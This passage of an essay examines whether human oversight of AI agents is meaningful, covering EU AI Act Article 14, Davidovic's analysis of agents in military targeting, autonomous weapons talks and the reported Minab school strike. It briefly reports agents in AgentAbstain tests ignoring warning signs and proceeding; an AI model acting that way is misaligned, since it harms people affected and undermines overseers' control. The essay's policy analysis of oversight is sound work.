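A strict reading of the duty could keep some agents off the market. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Under that reading, a provider could not excuse poor oversight by saying its agent is too complicated to oversee.

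Article 14 does not say what share of errors an overseer must catch. A provider might try to comply by adding a stop button, a dashboard and a warning about automation bias, but Green's evidence suggests the warning would do little. The testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, although they could have refused every one.

Regulators could ask for proof that oversight works. Macfarlanes' *The rise of AI agents and the impact on human oversight* suggests "reliance drills", which test overseers with planted errors. Requiring providers to publish the results before selling a high-risk agent would largely meet Green's demand for evidence. Article 14 does not clearly require this, so whether providers must do it depends largely on how regulators and courts interpret "effectively".

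### Agents in the kill chain

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that some military agents would make human oversight nearly meaningless even if a person approved every strike. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Davidovic is mainly concerned with data fusion, an early step that combines drone video, radar, intercepted messages and other sources into one picture.

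A commander might tell an agent that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and ask which one. The agent might search all the available cameras, find that three show a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes, and name the most likely truck. Older systems could only look for things someone had specified in advance. Davidovic identifies four features that make the newer agents useful, and argues that each moves some judgement from people to software.

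| Feature | What the agent can do | What people no longer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Send another drone to look, or ask a person for help | When the evidence is good enough |
| Interpretation | Treat a radar reading of 45 mph and a camera reading of 38 mph as the same vehicle | What conflicting reports mean |
| Pursuit of goals | Turn a broad order into smaller tasks and reorder them as things change | What the order requires in practice |
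| Memory | Treat a quiet area as dangerous because a similar pattern once came before an ambush | Which past events matter |

Developers could write a rule for when the agent must call a person, but if a language model has to judge whether the rule applies, the agent still largely controls when it calls someone.

Davidovic proposes a modest minimum requirement that human judgement be part of the explanation for why a strike happened. Data fusion largely determines which buildings become targets. If an agent fuses the data, a person's approval of the strike does little to explain why that target was chosen.

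The paper compares this to a police officer who tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near a murder and owns the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor files the charge, but the officer's omission best explains the mistake.

Davidovic considers three replies. The first is that people exercise judgement when they design and test the agent. Davidovic answers that the agent's changing goals and memory put its actions too far from what the developers intended. The second is that people could monitor the agent as it works, but it processes so much so quickly that they would need another AI system to do the monitoring. The third is that a person still makes the final decision, and the prosecutor example is meant to show why this isn't enough.

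One difficulty with the example is that commanders have always relied on evidence that someone else selected. When a human analyst selects it, a person's judgement still helps explain the strike, and the commander can ask what the analyst left out. Davidovic's argument is therefore most convincing when the commander sees only the agent's conclusion. Nobody can read everything the agent read, but an officer may still have time to check the target itself by looking at a recent photograph of one building, and that check could change the outcome.

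It is also unclear how much armies already use such agents. Davidovic discusses Lattice, a battle-management system from the defence company Anduril, but finds no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it. But in January 2026, the US Department of Defense published a strategy that calls for developing agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

Davidovic thinks a ban on agents for data fusion is unrealistic. The paper recommends better testing, including tests of people and agents working together, and limits that don't rely on a language model to interpret them. It also warns that when human approval can't change much, treating it as the main safeguard distracts from measures that might work.

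### Could agents make strikes more careful?

The features that worry Davidovic could also protect civilians. An agent that is unsure about a target could send a second drone instead of guessing. It could notice conflicting reports, or a change in a building's use since the last survey, that a tired analyst with hundreds of feeds would miss. If agents led to fewer mistaken strikes, it would be hard to justify requiring human decisions to the families of people who would die as a result.

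This is a serious argument, but Davidovic describes advantages that agents could have without measuring them. The same abilities can make an agent less careful. In one of the paper's examples, an agent remembers that shade once changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, so it may accept lower confidence the next time. Agents in the AgentAbstain tests often received a warning sign and carried on anyway.

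Even if agents made fewer mistakes per strike, commanders could cancel out the gain by ordering more strikes. Whether agents bring restraint therefore depends partly on the orders people give.

### What states have agreed

Autonomous weapons find, select and attack targets without human intervention. On November 21, 2026, states meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decided that a group of government experts will draft international rules on these weapons in 2027 and 2028. They did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a few can block the rest.

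The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. It repeated its call for "meaningful human control", which generally means that a person understands a decision and can change it, rather than just formally approving it.

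A draft text from December 2025, which Davidovic quotes, calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". But if the final rules apply only to weapons that attack without human intervention, they may not cover an agent that selects the evidence and leaves the final approval to an officer. An army could then satisfy the rules by adding an approval step, as an organisation might under the GDPR.

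Statements by the United States and China are even less specific. After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which could mean anything from studying the evidence for an hour to approving a list of fifty targets. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

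### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

In March, the New York Times reported that a preliminary investigation had found the United States at fault for the strike. Press reports citing US officials have since blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final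 decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether software proposed the school as a target, what the people who approved the strike saw, or how long they had to decide. The number of strikes doesn't show how much time they had. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but if 100 teams had shared the work equally, each could have spent more than two hours on a target.

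The reported causes also point to different failures. Outdated intelligence could have led even careful officers who used no AI to approve the strike. If officers relied too much on AI, they may have had better information and not looked at it. If someone gave a warning and others ignored it, a person had noticed the problem but could not stop the strike. A rule that a human must approve every strike would not necessarily have prevented any of these failures.

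### Time, information and authority

Both Article 14 and the weapons rules under discussion depend on whether the person in charge could realistically decide otherwise. That person needs enough time to think, information that does not all come from the system, and the authority to refuse.

| | Refusing a customer credit | Approving a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to read the application before the customer gets an answer | Enough to check this target, even when there are hundreds of others |
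| Information | The applicant's own records as well as the agent's recommendation | Recent images, and any reports the agent discarded |
| Authority | The employee can approve the credit without losing a bonus | The officer can stop the strike without punishment for the delay |

Inspectors could check most of this. They could compare the number of decisions with the number of reviewers and their hours, see which records the reviewers opened, and ask what happened to the last few reviewers who refused. They would also need to plant some errors to see whether reviewers catch them, since a low refusal rate proves little by itself.

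Someone could have all three and still judge badly, through inexperience or prejudice, as the judges in Green's examples may have done, so the test is a minimum. If an overseer fails it, the organisation can slow the system down, give it fewer decisions or hire more reviewers. If the organisation does none of these, it should have to justify the system as one that decides without a person, and the overseer's approval should not count in its favour.
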